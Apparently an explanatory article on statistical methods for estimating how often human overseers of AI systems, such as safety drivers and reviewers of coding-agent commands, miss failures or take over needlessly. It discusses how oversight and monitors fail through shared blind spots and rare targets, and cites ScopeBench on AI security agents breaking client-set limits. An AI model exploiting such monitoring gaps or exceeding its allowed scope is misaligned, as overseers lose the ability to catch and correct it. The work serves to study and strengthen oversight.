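Airports have long used planted failures to test security officers. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, bombs and knives into passengers' bags and record whether the officer notices. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, either because the item sat at an odd angle or position or because no attacker would have put it there. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items in bags.

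Officers at that airport caught 88% of planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. However, officers who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a certification test, so their results on planted images can still show who is better at the job.

Planting can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because it makes targets more common, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are lower when targets appear in, say, 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for the letters T and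 O among similar shapes. They found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when planted targets were added, compared with 68.0% without them, with no significant change in false alarms.

In another of their experiments, all the planted targets were the same letter, and the students got no better at finding the other letter. A company that plants only file deletions might therefore make its overseers better at catching deletions but learn little about whether they would notice a leaked password. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands limited this problem by showing each tester only one planted command.

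Expert re-review has a different weakness, which is that experts often disagree with each other. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that look for security holes stay within the limits a client has set. A language model judged whether each agent had broken the limits, and five human experts labelled 100 runs to check its judgments. All five experts agreed on only 68 of the runs. The model matched them on 67 of those 68, and eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two experts had also flagged. Most of a human overseer's measured false alarms could likewise be borderline cases.

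A replay such as Waymo's covers only the events that engineers feed into it. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They test their tasks by replaying one run that breaks the rules and one that follows them, which can't rule out a loophole that neither run used.

### Checking only the takeovers

The invented overseer in the first table took over in 258 of 10,000 cases, and 60 of those takeovers were justified. Suppose the team reviews only the takeovers. It finds 60 failures and 198 cases that weren't failures. Because the overseer took over in every reviewed case, sensitivity looks like 100% when it is really 60%, and specificity looks like 0% when it is really 98%.

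Checking only takeovers is the most extreme form of verification bias, because the checked cases can't include a missed failure or a case the overseer rightly left alone.

Now suppose the team also audits a random 500 of the other 9,742 cases and finds two failures. Simply pooling all the checked cases gives a sensitivity of 60 out of 62, or 97%. That is still far too high, because the team checked every takeover but only about 5% of the other cases. The Begg-Greenes method, which comes from medical research, scales up the audit to the whole group:

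missed failures = 9,742 × 2/500 = 39

sensitivity = 60 / (60 + 39) = 61%.

It also gives 9,703 cases rightly left alone and 198 needless takeovers, so specificity is 98%. If the team had checked only some of the takeovers, it would scale up those results in the same way.

The method assumes that the choice of cases to check depends only on recorded information, such as whether the overseer took over, and not on whether the case was a failure. Auditing cases that customers complained about would violate this assumption and make missed failures seem more common than they are. For this reason, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking a random share of the negative cases.

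In Day and colleagues' prostate cancer data, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted something suspicious. The Begg-Greenes method would use that one man's result to estimate the cancer rate among the other 220. Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation, which fills in the unknown results several times using a model fitted to the checked cases. It can use more information about each case, but it also assumes that checked cases are representative of similar unchecked ones.

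### When an audit finds few failures

The 61% estimate depends on finding exactly two failures among the 500 audited cases. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the number of failures found.

| Failures found in 500 cases | Estimated missed failures | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19 | 75% |
| 2 | 39 | 61% |
| 3 | 58 | 51% |
| 4 | 78 | 43% |

Chance could produce any of these rows. If the overseer really missed 40 failures, an audit of this size would find none about 12% of the time and four or more about 15% of the time. If the audit finds two, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 30% to 93%. If it finds none, the team shouldn't report 100%, because by the rule of three the overseer could still have missed as many as 58 failures, which would put sensitivity at 51%. Auditor mistakes matter as much as chance, since one wrong label moves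 the estimate by a whole row.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated 5,000 patients, 10% of them ill, and a screening test with an AUC of 0.75. This means the test had a 75% chance of ranking a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where guessing would have a 50% chance. About 10% of the patients then had a definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. When the researchers repeated the selection five times on the same patients, the AUC, corrected for this selection, ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

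Across 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected scores averaged close to 0.75, so the method had little bias. But the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 77% of the time. Examining 60% of patients raised that figure to 93%, but it fell to 67% when the 60% examined included hardly any missed cases. The number of missed cases the check finds therefore matters most, even when the check covers a large share of patients.

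Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. The corrected sensitivity in a heart disease study that found 32 missed cases was much more stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

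*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular chips, includes an audit of this kind. A model had filtered the fault reports, and two people independently reviewed 600 of those it had excluded, without seeing its reasons. Four should have stayed in. The researchers estimated that the filter had wrongly excluded 45 reports in total, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. It had therefore lost between 5% and 30% of the relevant reports, even though only 0.7% of the exclusions checked were wrong.

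### From the takeover rate to the failure rate

If a team knows its overseers' error rates, it can estimate how often the system fails from takeovers alone. By the formula given earlier, the takeover rate equals the false-alarm rate plus Youden's *J* times the failure rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides and dividing by *J* gives

failure rate = (takeover rate − false-alarm rate) / *J*.

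This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the invented overseer it gives (2.58% − 2%) / 0.58, or 1%, which is correct. The next table shows what happens if the team gets one of the error rates wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.2% |
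| 70% | 2% | 0.85% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.14% |
| 60% | 3% | Below zero |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by about a fifth at most, but an error of half a point in the false-alarm rate nearly doubles it or reduces it almost to zero, because most takeovers are needless. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. When 1% of cases are failures, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity.

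Measuring a false-alarm rate with that precision takes a lot of work. Even if a team checks 3,000 harmless cases and finds needless takeovers in 2% of them, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.5% to 2.5%. On that evidence alone, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.14% to 1.8%.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is useful for logs that nobody has checked, such as next month's, but it works only if the error rates stay the same. A team that has reviewed all its takeovers and audited the other cases doesn't need it, because 60 justified takeovers plus an estimated 39 missed failures already give a failure rate of 1%.

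### Combining the log with a checked sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The team checks a random sample of all cases, with and without takeovers, to see how far the takeover rate differs from the failure rate. It then subtracts that difference from the takeover rate in the full log:

estimate = takeover rate in log − (takeover rate in sample − failure rate in sample).

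Suppose the team checks another 1,000 random cases from the same month and finds 30 takeovers and 12 failures. The takeover rate in this sample is 1.8 percentage points higher than the failure rate, so the estimated failure rate for the month is 2.58% − 1.8%, or 0.78%.

A refined version, PPI++, controls how much the log affects the result:

estimate = failure rate in sample + λ × (takeover rate in log − takeover rate in sample).

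With λ at 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ at 0, the team ignores the log and uses only the cases it checked. The sample happened to contain more takeovers than usual (3% rather than 2.58%), so it probably also contains slightly too many failures. The best λ for this overseer is about 0.21, which lowers the estimate from 1.2% to 1.11%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how precise each method is. The table applies them to the invented overseer, with 10,000 cases in the log, 1,000 checked cases and a true failure rate of 1%. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth.

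| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Checked sample alone | 0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.51 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the checked sample | 0.85 |

Ordinary PPI does worse here than ignoring the log, because needless takeovers add more noise than justified ones remove. PPI++ helps only slightly, about as much as checking 14% more cases. With a better overseer, one with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would help as much as checking almost four times as many cases.

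Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbots, using language models as the noisy judges and 10% of the human choices as the checked sample. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

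The mathematics also works for human overseers, because it needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each case and a random checked sample. The measured gains may not carry over, though. The chatbots in that test won about half of their comparisons, so even a sample of 50 contained plenty of wins and losses. If a system fails in 1% of cases, a sample of 50 will usually contain no failures, and no formula can make up for their absence.

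When checked cases are scarce, rough limits on the error rates can help. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges taken from the checked sample. In tests with AI judges, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. The method introduces some bias, and if a team fixes an error rate at the wrong value, the bias remains however much data it collects.

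### Using error rates measured elsewhere

Checking cases takes a lot of work, so teams will want to measure error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler tested this with the two language models that the judges had ranked in the wrong order on biology. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates put Gemma, the better model, even further behind Qwen, by 33 and 22 points compared with about 12 in the raw verdicts. The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any difference between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

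With separate checks for each model, PPI++ got the order right but put Gemma 14 to 15 points ahead, about three times the true gap of 4.8 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and treating a large difference as a warning, but a small difference doesn't prove safety. In mathematics, the data were compatible with equal *J* values for the two models, and their true scores were almost identical. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

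Error rates can also differ between sets of cases from the same benchmark. The judge in *ScopeBench* had a specificity of 65.4% on the 100 runs that five experts had labelled and 90.5% in a later audit of new runs. It flagged 22.7% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.8 in which an automatic check hadn't already proved a violation. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives a true share of about 15% with the later specificity, but an impossible −18% with the earlier one.

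Differences between teams can be just as misleading. Suppose two teams supervise the same system, which fails in 1% of cases, and both catch 60% of failures, but one has a false-alarm rate of 1.5% and the other 2.5%. If the company applies the average of 2% to both, it will estimate a failure rate of 0.15% for the first team's cases and 1.85% for the second's, which is about twelve times as high.

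Improving the system can change how overseers behave. If they respond to rare failures as airport officers do to rare weapons, they will take over less readily as the system becomes safer, and both their sensitivity and their false-alarm rate will fall. Sensitivity measured when one case in 50 was a failure may therefore be too high an estimate for a version that fails in one case in 5,000.

Skills may fade too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. In procedures performed without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4% of the time before hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time afterward. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort could explain some of the drop.

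Gan and Gan also model an organisation that relies on an automatic checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But it stops paying for practice, so when the checker first fails it catches only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% for an organisation with a less informative checker. These figures come from the model's assumptions, but they show why a team that gives its overseers automatic alerts should also test the overseers with the alerts switched off.

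### Choosing which cases to audit

An audit can find more missed failures by checking a larger share of the cases that look risky, such as drives in which the car later swerved or approved commands that deleted files. The team then has to weight each failure it finds by the number of cases it represents. Suppose a simple rule marks 1,000 of the 9,742 cases without a takeover as risky, and those contain 30 of the 40 missed failures. If the team checks 200 of the risky cases and 300 of the other 8,742, each failure it finds counts as five in the risky group and about 29 in the other group.

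| Risky cases checked | Other cases checked | Standard error of the estimated 40 missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| About 51 (purely random audit) | About 449 | 27 |
| 200 | 300 | 20 |
| 400 | 100 | 30 |

Checking 200 risky cases reduces the error by about a quarter without extra work. Checking 400 makes the estimate worse than a purely random audit, because one failure among the 100 other cases would count as 87. The risk rule also has to use information recorded for every case, so that the team knows how likely it was to pick each one.

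*ScopeBench* used a similar design. An expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, and found 36 violations in the first group and none in the second. The judge had flagged 331 runs and cleared 882 in total, and weighting each group by its true size raises the judge's estimated specificity from 78% to 90.5%. The reported sensitivity of 100% is less certain, because finding no violations in 50 cleared runs is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 6% among all 882. At that rate, the judge would have missed around 50 violations, and its sensitivity would be about 82%.

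The expert in that audit didn't know the judge's verdict or which model had produced the run. Auditors of human overseers should likewise not know whether the overseer took over, since a takeover suggests that something was wrong. For driving, this means ending the recording just before the takeover, and ending comparable recordings without a takeover at similar moments. Having two people label each case independently, as in *TensorBound*, also shows how much the result depends on who labels the cases.

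Planted tests and audits work well together. A team can plant as many failures as it needs to estimate sensitivity for each type, and use an audit to estimate how common each type is in real use. For example, suppose overseers catch 90% of planted obvious failures and 20% of planted subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a sensitivity of 55%. If four in five real failures are subtle, the better estimate is 34%.

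Audits also need repeating, especially after a software update or a change of staff. A small random audit every month would reveal a large change sooner than a large audit every year, and the team could pool several months of results if nothing seemed to have changed. Every audit should include some ordinary-looking cases, since the risk rule can miss the same failures as the overseers. But in the example above, even if an audit found no failures among 300 ordinary cases, up to about 87 could still have been missed.

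## Can error rates be estimated when no case can be checked?

Every method in the previous section needs someone to establish whether at least some cases were failures, which is often impossible. A live takeover usually has one overseer, and once that person brakes, nobody learns what the car would have done. The team then knows only the takeover rate, which fits many combinations of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity. For example, both rows below give 258 takeovers in 10,000 cases.

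| Failure rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Justified takeovers | Needless takeovers | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 60 | 198 | 40 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.61% | 200 | 58 | 300 |

With a longer log, we could measure the takeover rate of 2.58% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is correct. If several overseers judge the same cases independently, however, their pattern of agreement can sometimes show which one is.

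### Learning from disagreement

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. One of their examples was a group of anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, with no correct answers to compare against. Applied to overseers, the method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote on each case, and then repeats two steps:

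1. Treat the current labels as true, and calculate the failure rate and each overseer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
2. Use those rates to calculate the chance that each case was a failure, given who took over. These chances become the new labels.

The procedure stops when the numbers no longer change. Statisticians call it expectation-maximisation, or EM.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe separately watch recordings of the same 40 drives and press a button if they would take over.

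| Who presses | Drives | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | No failure |
| Only Ben | 6 | No failure |
| Only Chloe | 6 | No failure |
| Ben and Chloe | 2 | Failure |
| All three | 6 | Failure |

By majority vote, eight of the 40 drives (20%) are failures. By that standard, Ana catches six of the eight and never takes over needlessly. Ben and Chloe each catch all eight but also take over in six of the other 32 drives, a false-alarm rate of 18.75%.

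The second step then reconsiders the two drives in which Ben and Chloe pressed and Ana didn't:

- if the drive was a failure: 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.050
- if it wasn't: 0.8 × 1 × 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.028
- chance of failure: 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.028) = 64%.

In the next round, each of these drives counts as 0.64 of a failure. Ana's sensitivity rises from 75% to 82%, Ben's and Chloe's false-alarm rates rise to 21%, and the chance that each of the two drives was a failure falls to 48%. After many more rounds, that chance settles at 10%, and Ben and Chloe each have a false-alarm rate of about 23%. At that rate, they would both press by coincidence in about 1.8 of the 34 or so harmless drives, which is close to the two drives in which they did. The majority vote had counted those two drives as misses by Ana, but they probably weren't.

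Forty drives are far too few for a real estimate, and the calculation assumes that Ben's and Chloe's mistakes are unrelated.

### Counting the unknowns

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains how many overseers such a method needs. Each overseer has an unknown miss rate and an unknown false-alarm rate, and the failure rate is also unknown, so with three overseers there are seven unknowns. The data are the shares of cases that show each pattern of takeovers. Three overseers can produce eight patterns, but the shares must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent.

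| Overseers | Unknown rates | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

At least three overseers are therefore needed. Even then, two solutions fit the data equally well, because "failure" and "no failure" can be swapped throughout. An analyst can usually rule one out by assuming that the overseers do better than chance.

The next table shows what three overseers would do with the same 10,000 cases if each had 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes were independent.

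| Overseers who take over | Failures | Harmless cases | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 22 | 0 | Over 99% |
| Two | 43 | 12 | 79% |
| One | 29 | 570 | 5% |
| None | 6 | 9,318 | Under 0.1% |

A majority vote would count 77 failures, 12 of them wrongly, when there were 100. The Dawid-Skene method would classify individual cases in the same way, but it would estimate a total close to 100 because it adds up the chances of failure in every row.

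Walter and Irwig found a similar difference in real data. Three radiologists had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. When the majority opinion was treated as correct, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases of thickening around the lungs. The model's estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%. But the 95% interval for the first radiologist ran from roughly 2% to 45%, even with an estimated total of about 90 cases. A team of overseers would need many failures in its recordings to estimate miss rates more precisely.

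### Two overseers in two settings

A team with only two overseers can still get as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns if both overseers judge cases from two settings. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Two overseers who review drives from both city streets and motorways provide three independent frequencies in each setting, six in all. There are also six unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each overseer, and a failure rate for each setting.

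The method makes three assumptions:

- The failure rate differs between the settings.
- Each overseer's error rates are the same in both settings.
- Once we know whether a case was a failure, one overseer's decision tells us nothing more about the other's.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second were truly positive, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of positive cases. The sanatorium study had also reported results for 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, of whom the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimated miss rates are close to these, although some of those patients may also be in the data Hui and Walter used.

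Overseers may not satisfy the second assumption. City failures might involve pedestrians while motorway failures involve lane changes, and an overseer may be better at spotting one kind. People also tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, which is a problem because the method needs settings with different failure rates.

Large samples are also necessary. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, reports that about 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

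### When every overseer misses the same failure

Suppose three overseers again have 60% sensitivity, but they all miss the same 40 failures, in which the car passes a cyclist too closely, and all take over in the other 60. Each person's record is the same as before, with 60 justified takeovers and 198 needless ones. But the Dawid-Skene method would now estimate about 60 failures and a sensitivity of 100%. It would count the 40 close passes as good driving, and adding seven more overseers who miss the same failures wouldn't correct the estimates.

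The estimates could get worse for an overseer who does notice the close passes. If Chloe cycles to work and takes over in all 40, while her two colleagues never do, the method would probably count those takeovers as false alarms. Her estimated false-alarm rate would then rise from 2% to 2.4%, even though she was right to take over. The method makes the opposite mistake when overseers share a false alarm. If all three brake for a plastic bag that the car was right to ignore, the method will record a failure.

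These errors happen because the method has no definition of failure. It finds the hidden labels that best explain who agreed with whom, and those labels may not match the harm or authorisation the team wanted to measure.

Partial overlap in observers' errors also distorts the estimates. Walter and Irwig point out that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients, which makes their estimated error rates too low. An observer who doesn't share those errors can then look less skilled than the others. One of their three radiologists had higher estimated error rates than the other two, but this could have been because those two shared mistakes.

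This problem is severe when language models act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Choosing only the best judge from each model family didn't restore independence. On one of four datasets, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. Its only clear gain over majority voting was 0.8 percentage points. Human overseers may be less alike than these models, but a company that trains all its safety drivers the same way shouldn't assume so.

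One remedy is to model the mistakes that judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, regardless of the correct label. In its three-judge example, a calculation that assumes the judges err independently picks the wrong label even though it uses each judge's true error rates. *JABER* (2026) estimates both whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, so that agreement doesn't automatically count as proof that the label is correct.

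Adding correlation terms requires more data, because with three overseers the basic model already uses all seven frequencies. A fourth overseer leaves six frequencies to spare, which an analyst could use to estimate some correlations or to test whether the independence assumption fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may fail to detect a problem. The test would be of little use for the close passes, because 40 more cases without a takeover look almost the same as 40 more good drives.

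The team needs information from outside the group. A random audit could find some of the close passes, though a small one might find none. Planting close passes would reveal the blind spot sooner, but only if someone thought to plant them. The team can add the results of either check to the Dawid-Skene calculation by fixing the chance of failure in those cases at 0% or 100%.

Another option is to add an observer that works differently. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that two tests err independently when they have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. For cars, the added observer might be a sensor that flags any pass within a metre of a cyclist. The sensor would also have false alarms and misses, but they would be less likely to coincide with a driver's.

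### Separate error rates in practice

Even when people make mistakes independently, estimating each person's error rates may not be worth the trouble. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the Dawid-Skene method with majority voting in a simulation. Twelve simulated raters judged whether products belonged in a category. Five were good, five were mediocre and two were usually worse than chance. The table shows the share of 1,500 labels that each method got right, averaged over 60 runs.

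| Votes per item | Majority, equal errors | Dawid-Skene, equal errors | Majority, more misses | Dawid-Skene, more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% | 86.8% | 97.5% |

In the "more misses" columns, raters were ten points less accurate on true members of the category and ten points more accurate on everything else. The advantage of the Dawid-Skene method grew from 6–7 points to 9–11, because it can treat a "yes" from a cautious rater as stronger evidence than a "no". Beskorovainyi also tried giving each rater a single weight that rose or fell with agreement. This barely improved on majority voting, since the weights of good and mediocre raters all reached the maximum.

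Overseers often miss failures at a far higher rate than they raise false alarms, so this result is encouraging. But half of the simulated items were true members of the category, whereas failures are usually rare. The raters also made their mistakes independently. Without the two worst raters, the advantage fell to 3–3.5 points.

The advantage of Dawid-Skene over a plain average can nearly disappear in small samples. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the scores of five language-model judges using both methods. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid-Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for the plain average. On only 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 for Dawid-Skene and 0.526 for the average.

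#### Training on the estimated labels

The Dawid-Skene method can also clean up preference data for training language models. If several people have compared the same answers, it can estimate each rater's error rate, which the robust losses described earlier need. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO.

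They give each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater answers "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" for each possible true preference. A rater who avoids committing, for example, will have high values in the "tie" column. After estimating these tables, they drop every comparison whose most likely label is a tie. They also give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree:

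weight = ½ × [1 + tanh((1 − entropy of the votes) / λ)],

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 here, and λ controls how sharply agreement matters. The entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. If five raters are equally reliable and λ is 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. Ordinary DPO would treat both as equally certain.

Huang and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two datasets with DPO and two of its variants. They used three measures of how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Adding RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and lowered four. With DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for Llama but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for Qwen.

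Some of the benefit probably comes from discarding doubtful comparisons. The share of MultiPref comparisons labelled as ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. When the researchers instead removed the comparisons that raters had said they were least confident about, Llama's win rate on difficult questions rose to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as the full method's. This simpler filter helped little or not at all on the other two measures. Without the estimated error rates, RGPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on two of the three measures.

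The second dataset, HelpSteer2, didn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of the rater's identity, so the ratings attributed to one rater could come from many people. MultiPref's scores for individual raters also need care, because the raters with the lowest estimated reliability had mostly labelled very few comparisons.

Their test concerned helpfulness, on which people can reasonably disagree. In safety data, the method could give little weight to the one rater who recognises a dangerous answer, for the same reason it would misjudge Chloe's takeovers. Sending such disagreements to an expert would be safer than settling them by the raters' estimated reliability.

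### Outcomes that depend on the overseer's decision

A team can detect some failures without a reference standard, because the harm becomes visible after the overseer lets the system continue. If a programmer approves a command that deletes the wrong files, the team finds out, but if the programmer refuses it, nobody learns what would have happened. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A standard example is bail, where a court can see whether a defendant commits another crime only if a judge releases them.

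*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) analyses how differences between decision-makers can help. Suppose a company randomly splits 20,000 commands from a coding agent equally between a lenient reviewer and a strict one.

| Reviewer | Approved, no harm | Approved, harm | Refused, outcome unknown | Possible harm rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
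| Lenient | 9,200 | 300 | 500 | 3% to 8% |
| Strict | 7,760 | 240 | 2,000 | 2.4% to 22.4% |

The low end of each range assumes that none of the refused commands would have caused harm, and the high end assumes that all of them would have, as in the earlier range for trials that end in a takeover. Because commands were assigned at random, both reviewers received the same mix, apart from chance differences, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which here leaves 3% to 8%. Both limits come from the lenient reviewer's range, but when reviewers refuse different kinds of commands, the combined range can be narrower than any single reviewer's.

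An exact figure requires a stronger assumption. The lenient reviewer approved 1,500 more commands than the strict one, and 60 more did harm, which is 4% of the difference. If those extra commands were typical of all commands, the overall harm rate would also be 4%, and 100 of the 500 commands the lenient reviewer refused would have been harmful. The data can't confirm this. The extra commands may not be typical, because reviewers are likely to disagree mainly about doubtful commands, which may be less safe than routine ones but less dangerous than those everyone refuses.

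Chen and colleagues describe cases where the exact calculation works, such as when the log contains everything needed to predict harm. They consider that assumption too strong for many real uses. In a test on 10,459 loan records with simulated loan officers, classifiers trained on the ranges were more accurate than those trained on the exact formula, even when its assumption was true. The formula divides one estimate by another, which probably made it less stable.

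Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, similarly find that without assumptions about how people select cases, the data give only a range for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. Exact values are possible if, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision to let one proceed is unrelated to how it would turn out. This condition fails if a safety driver brakes after seeing a pedestrian glance at a phone and the log doesn't record the glance.

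Even the range depends on how the company assigns cases. If strict drivers work in the city and lenient ones on motorways, their records cover different problems, so the company would have to compare drivers on the same routes at similar times. The range also holds only if the overseer affects the outcome solely by stopping the system or letting it continue. A reviewer who edits a command before approving it changes what the team wanted to measure.

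No amount of variation helps with cases that every overseer stops. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of going ahead. They propose treating the experts' decision as the true label when experts almost always agree. For takeovers, this would mean recording a failure wherever nearly everyone steps in. That may be sensible for a command to erase a live database, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a misconception. If every driver wrongly distrusts the car at a particular junction and takes over, there would be no record of the car handling it correctly.

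### Showing the same recordings to several overseers

These methods require several people to judge the same episodes, which ordinary supervision doesn't provide. The simplest way to get such judgments is to show recorded episodes to several people separately. Walter and Irwig suggest three to five observers. With four, a team could partly check whether the observers' errors are independent. If each of the four watched 1,000 episodes of 30 seconds, the total viewing time would be about 33 hours.

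If 1% of cases are failures, 1,000 random episodes will contain only about ten. The team should therefore include more of the episodes that look risky and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. It should also end each recording before any live takeover, so that reviewers don't see it. Using reviewers with different training, and adding some episodes whose correct label is known, makes it easier to find mistakes the reviewers share.

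The results can then help to estimate the live overseer's sensitivity. Suppose the failure probabilities estimated from the viewers' decisions sum to 50 after weighting, and episodes with a live takeover contribute 30 of that. The estimated sensitivity is then 30/50, or 60%. This figure will be too high if the viewers and the live overseer miss the same failures.

Reviewing a recording is easier in some ways than supervising live. Viewers know that somebody chose the clip for a reason, and they haven't just spent three uneventful hours in the car. But they have less evidence, because they can't feel the car brake or turn their heads to look at a cyclist. Nobody gets hurt if they wait too long, and they can't see how the car would respond if they stepped in. Their error rates therefore don't carry over to live supervision, even if they label the episodes well. To measure attention on the job,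 a team still needs planted tests during real shifts.

Permission prompts are easier to replay, because a second programmer can see the same text and take the same time to answer. But that programmer doesn't know the project as well and has nothing at stake. When an agent proposes to delete old branches from a shared server, four reviewers can agree that the command is dangerous, but only the user knows whether they meant "clean up old branches" to include the ones on the server.
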